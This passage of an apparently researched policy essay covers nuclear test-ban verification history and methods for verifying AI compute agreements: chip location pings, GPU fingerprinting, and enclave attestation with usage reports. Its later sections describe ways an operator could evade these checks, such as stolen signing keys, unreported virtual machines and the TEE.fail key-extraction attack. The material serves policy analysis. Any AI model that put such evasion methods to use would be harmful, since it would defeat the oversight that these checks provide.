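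When the two sides began observing the treaty in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring network reported Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. In 1977 its scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates should be lowered, but to avoid underestimating Soviet tests it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. This made legal tests near the limit more likely to look like violations than they would have with the full correction. Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but all were within the scatter expected from measurement error.

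US officials also misdescribed the error. They said the method was accurate to within a factor of 2, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered this good enough, but in the 1980s Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. A 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less only about once in 40 times, so a cheater could not count on such a low reading. But an honest state that tested at exactly 150 kilotons would get a reading above the limit half the time, even with an accurate correction.

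One straightforward way to reduce the error was to combine estimates from different types of seismic wave. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, their combined factor is *K*^(1/√*Z*), so two methods with a factor of 2 give 1.6 and three give 1.5. The other was to calibrate the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. The treaty's protocol required both sides to exchange such data, but only on ratification. The United States did not seek ratification, so the two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

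President Reagan asked for a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable. They estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. In 1986 his administration predicted accuracy within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar types of rock, though officials speaking publicly often left out the condition about rock. For yields near 150 kilotons, misjudging the cable's distance from the bomb by one meter changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement.

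CORRTEX could not help verify a comprehensive ban either, because technicians have to know in advance where the bomb will go off. Soon after leaving the Reagan administration in 1988, a deputy assistant secretary of defense said that officials who wanted to slow progress toward a ban saw this limitation as an advantage. His statement is stronger evidence of motive than the judgment of van der Vink and Paine, because he had served in the administration they were criticizing.

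### Stations in Kazakhstan and a joint test in Nevada

In 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up a few seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet teams set off chemical explosions of known size to calibrate seismic measurements in the area. One station clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion from 255 kilometers away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at about the same time.

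The project showed that Moscow would admit foreign instruments near a sensitive site, and that nearby stations could detect very small explosions. It did not show that the stations could detect a hidden nuclear test, because the Soviet hosts cooperated and the scientists knew about the explosions in advance. Seismologists still disagreed about whether results from a few stations would apply to the rest of the country. The US government had missed an earlier chance to collect such data. In 1979 it proposed an American station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and Moscow accepted, but Washington withheld the equipment under export controls imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

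In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government let the other's scientists observe a nuclear test. Several dozen Soviet scientists watched the Americans use CORRTEX in Nevada. According to a *Washington Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield, and US officials insisted that the test had been within the limit.

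If 140 was the true yield, CORRTEX was off by 11 to 16 percent, well within its claimed accuracy. A single explosion cannot show which method is better in general, but this one showed that a sound instrument can indicate a violation that never happened. The following year, a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Scientists also had seismic recordings from Norway for four of those tests, and all four seismic estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields, the accuracy the administration had claimed for CORRTEX.

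In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. Both governments had by then negotiated detailed verification protocols, and on 25 September the Senate unanimously approved ratification, 16 years after the treaty was signed. The joint experiment had let both sides practice on-site measurement, but the thaw in the Cold War also made agreement easier. The administration said it would consider no further limits on testing until the protocols had been in use for an unspecified period.

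### The comprehensive ban and North Korea's tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. Years earlier, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, had called a verifiable ban of this kind "a contradiction in terms". The paper, *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, argued that no technology could give absolute assurance about very small tests. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that some tests would always be too small to monitor with high confidence, but thought a government could call a comprehensive ban adequately verifiable if its benefits outweighed the harm that undetected tests might do.

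The same disagreement came up when the Senate considered the treaty in October 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, supporters argued that tests too small to detect would not affect the strategic balance, while opponents believed that secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage. The Senate rejected the treaty after hurried hearings and three days of debate. Pierce Corden, writing for the American Physical Society, says senators also worried about maintaining US weapons without testing them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, only one witness spoke specifically about verification, in a closed session, and many supposedly undecided senators had already made up their minds. The vote is therefore poor evidence of whether the monitoring was good enough.

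In 2002 a committee of the US National Academies judged that a state could not confidently hide an underground test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons from a fully working network, even if it tried to evade detection. The treaty's monitoring network later detected all six tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017, including a first explosion of less than a kiloton. After one of these tests, Ploughshares' *Bombers vs. verifiers* quoted an analyst who expected the United States to ratify the treaty within a year, but it still has not done so. North Korea had announced its tests and fired them at a known site, with no apparent attempt to muffle the explosions in a cavity. The tests showed that the network worked well in real conditions, but gave skeptics little reason to stop worrying about a state that did use a cavity.

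### An accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide it. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

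The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network, first said that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) added that its instruments had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tons at which the network can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear explosion. It said nobody could assess the cause with confidence from that data alone.

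Other evidence has not settled the matter. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves, which can indicate an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. It could neither confirm nor refute the US claim. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test on that date, although a small test deep underground might leave little to photograph. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that Chinese diplomats have cited the network's first statement to support their denial, but the network would also be expected to miss a test that was decoupled, as the US alleges.

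A decoupled test of this size is at least physically plausible. A second National Academies report, from 2012, estimated that a cavity in rock would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, compared with 70 in salt, as Liang explains. China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, where a fully decoupled 400-ton test would look like 10 to 20 tons. The 2012 committee also thought that the tester would struggle to predict the muffling. A successful test could still be useful, because explosions between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help a state improve its weapon designs, so the concern of the treaty's opponents is not trivial.

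The treaty allows on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but only once it enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) concluded that without an inspection, and after so many years, outsiders can hardly decide the dispute in either government's favor. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). In October, Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported that American and Chinese officials had begun informal talks about visiting each other's nuclear sites, and that the United States was open to discussing test sites.

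### Moving goalposts or a real way to cheat?

The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit shows most clearly how the standard of proof changed. The first administrations to apply the treaty accepted the factor-of-2 error, but a later one treated it as a reason to suspect cheating. Officials then demanded an instrument that could not monitor a comprehensive ban, although better seismic data from the Soviet Union could have resolved much of their concern.

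In 1959 the critics had a better case. The Hardtack II signals were weaker than expected, and Sterling later confirmed that a cavity could muffle a nuclear explosion. Some of the critics may also have wanted to keep testing, but their motives do not affect the physics. Later research measured how much a cavity muffles an explosion and set a rough upper limit on the yields that a state could hide. The accusation against China concerns yields for which the problem remains unsolved.

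A standard fixed in advance could have prevented much of the trouble in the 1980s. The two governments could have agreed on the bias correction, or at least on how to calculate it, and on how many readings above 150 kilotons would count as evidence of a violation. The treaty did some of this by allowing for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year and providing for the exchange of calibration data. The mistake was delaying that exchange until ratification, because a government that did not want to ratify could then prolong the uncertainty.

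Fixing the standard would have worked less well in 1959. The Geneva experts had given a figure of 5 kilotons, but new data undermined it within months. If the United States had been bound by that figure, it would have had to rely on a network that could not do what the experts promised. A better rule would have let either side reopen the standard by demonstrating a new method of evasion, with a deadline for testing it. As it was, seven years passed between Latter's calculation and the Sterling test. No technical standard could have settled whether the United States should stop testing, which van der Vink and Paine consider the real disagreement.

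The War on the Rocks article expects the problem to be harder for AI. It considers a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Records of chip use could help verify the agreement, but they might also reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power. If negotiators limit the records to protect such secrets, some uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents can cite it to demand more access. The article therefore proposes a monitoring system that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. It says it is still "conjecture" whether engineers can build such a system for the largest data centers and make it hold up against a hostile state.

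## Checking where chips are by timing their replies

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time sets an upper limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

Most research on the method aims to stop smuggling rather than to verify a treaty. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces them, has no reliable way to know where a chip goes after its first export, according to a researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Verifying a treaty would be harder than catching smugglers because the method would have to work against a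 state.

### How a reply limits a chip's distance

The check has five steps.

1. The landmark server sends the chip a long random number, called a challenge, and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the challenge with the secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server notes when the signature arrives and checks it against the chip's public key.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance, which defines a circle around it.
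5. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the circles.

The challenge is random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

The distance limit follows from the speed of light. If *T* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, the signal covers at most *cT* in total. Half of that is the journey out, so the distance *d* between server and chip satisfies

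*d* ≤ *cT*/2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Light in optical fiber is about two-thirds as fast, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. A cautious verifier would use 150 km, because a cheater could use radio instead of fiber, and radio signals in air travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

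Suppose an owner declares that a chip is near Singapore when it is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal from a landmark server in Singapore would have to travel 5,200 km there and back, which takes at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, or 26 in a straight fiber. A chip near Singapore can reply within a few milliseconds. If a correctly signed reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km of the server and cannot be in Shenzhen.

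More servers narrow the area. If the Singapore server gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km of it. If a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from Singapore, gets a reply in 1.5 milliseconds, the chip is also within 225 km of that server. The overlap is about 215 km wide along the line between the two cities.

Owners can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but they cannot make it look nearer, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close, while a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because network congestion also delays replies. If a chip in Singapore took 30 milliseconds to reply, the timing would show only that it was within 4,500 km of the server timing it, a range that includes Shenzhen.

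The verifier can reduce false alarms by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply. If a quarter of an honest chip's replies are fast enough, and delays vary independently, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is about 0.3 percent. Repetition does not help a cheater whose chip is in Shenzhen, since every reply from there takes at least 17 milliseconds. It also does not help an honest owner whose traffic always takes a long detour. That owner would need a closer landmark server.

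Signing also takes time. If the verifier counts that time as travel, the distance limit still holds but grows by 150 km for each millisecond of signing. The verifier could subtract the expected signing time to get a smaller circle, but the guarantee would then also depend on the assumption that no cheater can sign faster than expected.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that such methods are accurate to between about 10 and 1,000 km. It also warns that owners could use private fiber lines, which are faster than the congested public internet. This could mislead a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but it does not affect the limit of 150 km per millisecond, which already assumes a perfect connection.

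### What the guarantee depends on

Physics guarantees only that whatever signed the reply is within the circle. The check gives information about a particular chip only if several other things are also true.

| Assumption | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|
| Only the registered chip can sign with its key | Another device answers, and the verifier credits the reply to a chip that is elsewhere |
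| Landmark servers are where the verifier thinks they are and report times honestly | The circles have the wrong centers or the wrong sizes |
| Nobody can predict the challenge | A distant chip can appear nearer than it is |
| The manufacturer gives each identity to only one chip | Two chips share one entry in the register |
| The register lists every chip | The verifier never contacts the missing ones |
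| The chip is switched on and connected | The verifier cannot tell a chip in storage from a diverted one |

IAPS thinks that ping-based checks combined with a central register of chips would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state opponents, but says that moderately and highly advanced opponents could still manipulate the checks. The most serious concern is theft of the secret key, as Scher and Thiergart warned.

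The assumption about the manufacturer matters more in a treaty than in export control. When the United States looks for smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia is at least subject to the verifier's laws. If China had to verify chips in American data centers, it would rely on identities issued by a company subject to American law. The United States would face the same problem with chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. A treaty would therefore need a way to check how manufacturers issue keys, as well as where the chips are.

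### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Developers have demonstrated the basic method on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The demonstration used Google's commercial cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier might not have to build a new network. The article gives no distances or error rates and mentions no attempt to cheat, so the demonstration it describes is a laboratory prototype.

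Google may use something similar on its own AI chips to protect them against theft. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* attributes this to two sources who spoke to Reuters. If they are right, a large operator finds location checks useful in practice. But Google owns both the chips and the data centers, so its use of the checks would not show that they work against an operator trying to hide where its chips are.

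In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers could use to monitor their chips. The company told Wccftech, a hardware news site, that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. It also said that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-center chips and that customers could use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits.

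A program on the customer's server sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system estimates the chips' location from this data and from communication delays. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, the service can cryptographically confirm a chip's integrity only for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. This excludes the H100 and H200, which belong to an older generation.

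The rollout is good evidence that a company can collect this kind of data from many chips at once. It is much weaker evidence about cheating, because the 100,000 chips belong to customers who installed the software, mostly voluntarily until now. Nvidia's announcement gives no error rate. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or penalize customers who ignore it.

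### CSET's comparison with other ways to locate a chip

The most detailed comparison of location methods is a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

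The comparison covered five categories of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning (GPS), methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and ping-based checks. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

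Accuracy alone is not enough to verify a chip's location. IAPS puts GPS error at between 3 and 100 meters in most cases, far better than any ping-based check. But someone can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment, and the real signal may not reach the inside of a data center. Methods based on nearby networks can be accurate to between 50 and 500 meters in cities, but they rely on public infrastructure that IAPS considers insecure.

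*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rated several of the same methods on how effectively they enforce export controls.

| Method | Meets CSET's four criteria? | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspections | No | High, for a similar method |
| Video inspections | No | Medium |
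| Inventory management tools | No | Not rated |
| GPS | No | Not rated |
| Network-based location | No | Not rated |
| Ping-based checks | Yes | High |

A similar method is to ask owners, at short notice, to send back randomly chosen chips. Part of the disagreement may come from applying different standards. Avellar and Grunewald consider a method worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. That is reasonable for export controls, where catching some smugglers deters others. A treaty verifier facing a state would need a standard closer to CSET's security criterion, and would have to test whether ping-based checks meet it.

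The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, they estimated the cost of ping-based checks and physical inspections and how many diverted chips each method would be expected to find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET still recommends adding a small number of inspections, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

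The result held in all 10 million simulated scenarios, so it does not depend on one favorable choice of inputs. But the simulation did not test the equipment, so it cannot show whether a state has found a way to forge replies. Detections per dollar is also a better measure for an agency with a small budget than for a government deciding whether to trust a rival.

Other published estimates suggest that either method would be cheap compared with the chips. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. IAPS's own study gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and run it for several years. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would have a 95 percent chance of detecting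 the diversion of a random chip within six months. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price.

At those prices, inspecting a million chips costs about as much as the smallest network of new landmark servers. Inspecting 10 million would cost $25 million a year, while the servers might cost no more than before, so pings become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows. But $25 million a year is still small compared with the roughly $500 billion purchase price of the chips. Two governments that distrust each other would have good reason to pay for both methods, because an inspector would notice an empty rack even if someone had used the missing chip's stolen key to fake its replies.

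### Identifying a chip by its fingerprint

If keys are vulnerable, the verifier could instead identify a chip by physical differences that arise during manufacturing. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a program that measures these differences. The program makes many parts of the chip race to read a shared counter and add one to it, and records the order in which they succeed. This order varies from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint.

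A random number called a seed determines which parts race and how long each waits. The verifier sends a new seed each time, so an owner cannot reuse an earlier answer. Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and record the results for later comparison.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the record and the other two as later checks. When they matched a single new run to the most similar recorded one, they identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 97.3 to 99.5). When they used the better match of two new runs, they were right every time (95 percent confidence interval, 98.5 to 100).

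These results are encouraging for identification, but the task was easier than a verifier's. Matching each run to the most similar of 24 known chips always picks one of them, even if the run came from a chip outside the group. A verifier would have to decide whether a reply is close enough to the declared chip's record to accept, so the important figures would be how often the wrong chip passes (the false-accept rate) and how often the right chip fails (the false-reject rate). Tee and Happel found that runs from the same chip were generally much more alike than runs from different chips, but they report neither rate.

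They also say they would need to test more chips and check that fingerprints stay the same after transport, after a restart and at different temperatures. Even the perfect result is compatible with an error rate of 1.5 percent, which would mean 1,500 errors each time a verifier checked 100,000 chips.

Recording fingerprints in advance could also take a long time. Daily checks over five years would use about 1,825 seeds. With eight runs per seed at 2.9 seconds per run, the manufacturer would need almost 12 hours for every chip.

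Timing is a bigger problem when the fingerprint is used as evidence of location. The verifier measures the 2.9-second computation and the signal's travel time together. One percent of the run time is 29 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel through fiber to a point about 2,900 km away and back. If an owner could make the program run 1 percent faster, the time saved could hide a move from Singapore to Shenzhen, which are less than 2,900 km apart.

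Tee and Happel recognize this danger. They say the run time must be consistent and an owner must not be able to speed up the program, for example by running the chip above its normal speed. But they report only a run time of about 2.9 seconds and don't say how much it varied. They also did not try to locate a chip, so the experiment is evidence that chips have recognizable fingerprints but not that fingerprints can reveal where chips are.

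A much shorter program might solve the problem. If an owner could speed it up by 10 percent, it would have to run in less than about 170 milliseconds to keep the time saved below the 17 milliseconds that separate Singapore from Shenzhen. It would also have to remain just as distinctive. The verifier couldn't use a slow fingerprint for identity and a fast signature for distance, because nothing would prove that both came from the same chip.

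### Objections from industry and from China

Chip companies and their trade groups have argued that location checks would not work at scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both statements, citing MIT Technology Review. Foster has an interest in the outcome, and Nvidia did not put the remark in writing or confirm it.

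Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, since a company would be unlikely to require its customers to use software that it thought could not work. Collecting approximate locations at scale now looks feasible. It is still unclear whether the results would be reliable when owners try to falsify them, so the trade association's word "untested" remains fair on that point.

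Critics also disputed the timetable. An early version of the law gave companies 180 days, while major changes to a chip's design typically take two or three years, according to Transformer. Supporters reply that Nvidia's chips already contain the keys and would need only a software update, not a redesign. IAPS estimated that this might take as little as six months.

A 2025 article on Tech Policy Press raises the more basic objection that a chip's location means little unless we also know who is using it. If a chip is in Singapore, its user might be a US firm, or a middleman linked to China who is using it to train models. The objection is correct, and better timing would not resolve it. Location checks can still find chips in the wrong country, which is all their supporters need for export control.

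The other main objection concerns outside control of the chips. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently in response to the proposed law. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or backdoors and should not have them. A chip can answer a ping without either. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defense of the law, quotes a clause stating that the law does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch.

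That answers the objection to the current text, but not the worry about later measures. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to propose a stricter law next year. Advanced chips would need a license to operate, and someone would have to verify it before a chip could connect. IAPS also discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip if a regulator could not confirm its location. A Chinese official who suspects that location checks are a step toward remote control can therefore cite American proposals for such control.

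A treaty could reduce this worry by letting both governments inspect the software that answers the pings and by applying the same rule to chips from both countries. If the rule covered only one country's chips, buyers who object to tracking could switch to the other's. Transformer mentions Huawei as a possible beneficiary, although Huawei's chips were far behind American ones in quality and scale when the article appeared.

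### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the bill, the Chip Security Act, in Congress in May 2025. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location verification on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and it is now part of a package that senators may add to the annual defense bill, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* and the text of the committee's version.

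That version would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that ping-based verification is only one of about four options, and that "periodic" inspections would also qualify. Rehman has no legal training, but the wording supports her criticism that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

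Congress had not passed the bill by 3 December 2026. The head of an AI safety advocacy group told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures before Congress would pass. Even if this bill passes, the Secretary could choose inspections over pings. If the Secretary chooses pings, the law could produce the first record of how the method performs against people trying to evade it. Those people would be smugglers, though, and a state with the same chips could do more to evade it.

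### What location checks would add to a treaty

In a hostile test of a location check, a red team would try to make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. A check that passed would prove where registered chips are while they are switched on and connected.

A pass would be most useful for a rule about declared sites. Regular location checks could keep the inspectors' list of chips up to date between visits. But a treaty would require more precision than export control does. A limit of several hundred kilometers is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China. To show that it is in one declared data center rather than another building 50 km away, the verifier would need a reply within about a third of a millisecond, including the chip's signing time.

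Only a server very close to the data center could get such a reply. If the data center is 1,000 km inside a country's borders, a server outside the country can never show that a chip there is less than 1,000 km from the server. The verifier would therefore have to place landmark servers on the prover's territory and protect them from tampering. The check would then partly depend on the kind of physical access it was supposed to replace.

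A location check would not show what the chips are computing. The Standard notes that some Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centers, so the chips' user could also be in another country.

Chips that don't reply would be a further difficulty. Avellar and Grunewald note that ping-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. In the earlier example, a state has 500,000 declared chips, and the smallest violation that matters is 5,000 chips. If 1 percent of the declared chips are offline for ordinary reasons at any time, 5,000 chips are already not replying. A treaty would have to limit how long a chip may go without replying before its owner must show it to an inspector, and that limit would have to be much shorter than the three months a forbidden training run might take.

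## Having chips report how they are used

A location check can show that a chip is in a declared building, but not whether it is training a forbidden model there. To help the verifier find out, the chip could keep a record of its work, sign it and send it to the verifier. These usage reports would mainly help verify compliance with a rule against large training runs at declared sites. They could also help show that an operator runs only models that have passed agreed safety tests.

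Servers that can do part of this are already on sale, but their makers designed them to keep out malicious software and prying administrators. A state that wants to break a treaty also owns the building, so its engineers can take the servers apart.

### From a secret key to a signed report

A verifier can believe a signed report only if every earlier step was sound, starting with the chip's manufacture. Engineers call these steps a chain of trust. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written during a MIRI fellowship, describes the chain for servers with secure enclaves, also known as trusted execution environments (TEEs). Applied to a usage report, the chain has five steps.

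1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that lets others recognize the chip's signatures.
2. When the server starts, a small program in read-only memory loads the next program, after checking that it carries an approved signature. Each program loads the next until the operating system is running.
3. The chip takes a fingerprint of each program as it loads and combines the fingerprints into one number, called the measurement.
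4. The approved software runs the AI work inside the enclave and records it.
5. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the measurement and a commitment to the record. The verifier checks the signature and certificate, and compares the measurement with the expected value.

The measurement is a single short number, no matter how many programs the chip loads. For each program *P*, the chip replaces the current measurement *M* with *H*(*M*, *H*(*P*)), where *H* is the function that computes a fingerprint. Changing any program, or the order in which they load, changes the final number.

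An AI server needs two such reports because a general-purpose processor (CPU) runs the operating system while AI chips (GPUs) do most of the computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a current Nvidia GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the whole chain of attestation has been verified. Encryption then protects the model and its data inside the chips and on the links between them.

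NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says that attestation typically happens once, at startup. The verifier therefore learns which software started, and has to trust that software to keep an accurate record while it runs. Gloria Z warns that someone who exploits a flaw in the operating system could change the programs after startup. The startup measurement can also omit something important. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service, it stressed the danger of leaving settings out. If the logging setting were left out, an operator could turn logging off and the measurement would still match.

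### An example report, and the work it could miss

Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 chips at one site run only approved models. One chip's report for one hour might contain the following entries.

| Entry | Example | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Number 4,107 in the register | The chip's signature |
| Freshness | The verifier's random number | Nobody could have signed it in advance |
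| Software | Measurement of the approved inference program | The fingerprints taken at startup |
| Model | Commitment to an approved model's weights | The approved program's record |
| Work | Inference only, 1.4 × 10^18 operations | The approved program's record |
| Data | Commitments to inputs and outputs | The operator can reveal samples later |

A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second could have done 3.6 × 10^18 in that hour, so the report accounts for about 40 percent of its capacity. The rest may be idle time, since AI software rarely keeps a chip fully busy, or it may be hidden work. The report covers only one virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the hardware with others. Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second virtual machine that reports nothing.

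Even a small hidden share could matter. If 1 percent of the site's capacity goes unreported, the operator has 10^17 hidden operations per second. At that rate it would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty drafted by MIRI, in about 116 days.

Gloria Z suggests several ways to narrow the gap. Counters inside the chip could measure how much work it did, although researchers have used such counters to extract secrets from enclaves. Power and network measurements could expose work missing from the reports. The verifier could also demand, without warning, a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights. If the operator had replaced those weights in the chip's memory, the answer would arrive too late. She still considers tightly limiting unreported work a problem for which nobody has a settled design.

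### Reports from enclaves already on sale

Lucid Computing's approach uses the enclaves that AMD, Intel and Nvidia already sell. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, Lucid's software runs inside an enclave and determines whether the chip is running a particular model or training one. It sends out only a yes or a no, which limits what the verifier can learn about the operator's business.

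Apple, Google and WhatsApp have used enclaves at scale to build private AI services, in which a user's device checks the server's attestation much as a treaty verifier would. Gloria Z argues that the market will therefore pay for much of the engineering. She also concedes that a company gains little from making its product withstand a hostile state, so the market is least likely to pay for that protection, which a treaty needs most.

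A research prototype called PAL\*M goes further than commercial services. It uses Intel processors and Nvidia H100 chips to attest to properties of large models. *PAL\*M* (2026) assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware or swaps the GPUs. The prototype can therefore show that such reports are technically possible, but not that they would be reliable in a hostile data center.

Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. NVIDIA reports that inference on its Blackwell chips runs at up to 98 percent of normal speed with the protections on, though this is NVIDIA's own best-case figure and does not measure security. The protection covers groups of up to eight GPUs, but Gloria Z notes that the most advanced models are too large for a single enclave.

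The next substantial test of a whole reporting system would be Lucid Computing's proposed testbed, which combines several kinds of evidence so that a single broken key would not defeat it. Lucid Computing expects the hardest part of scaling up to be the number of added devices and the need to prove that each one is installed correctly.

### Physical attacks on attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private firm published an attack called TEE.fail on the enclaves of current Intel and AMD server processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), they needed physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. In some cases they extracted the secret attestation key from a fully updated machine that still counted as trusted.

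The researchers obtained the key, which must stay secret for any report to be trusted. SecurityWeek reported that they also used stolen keys to compromise Nvidia's GPU attestation, which let them run AI workloads without any enclave protection. A state could do the same to train a forbidden model while its servers appeared to run approved software.

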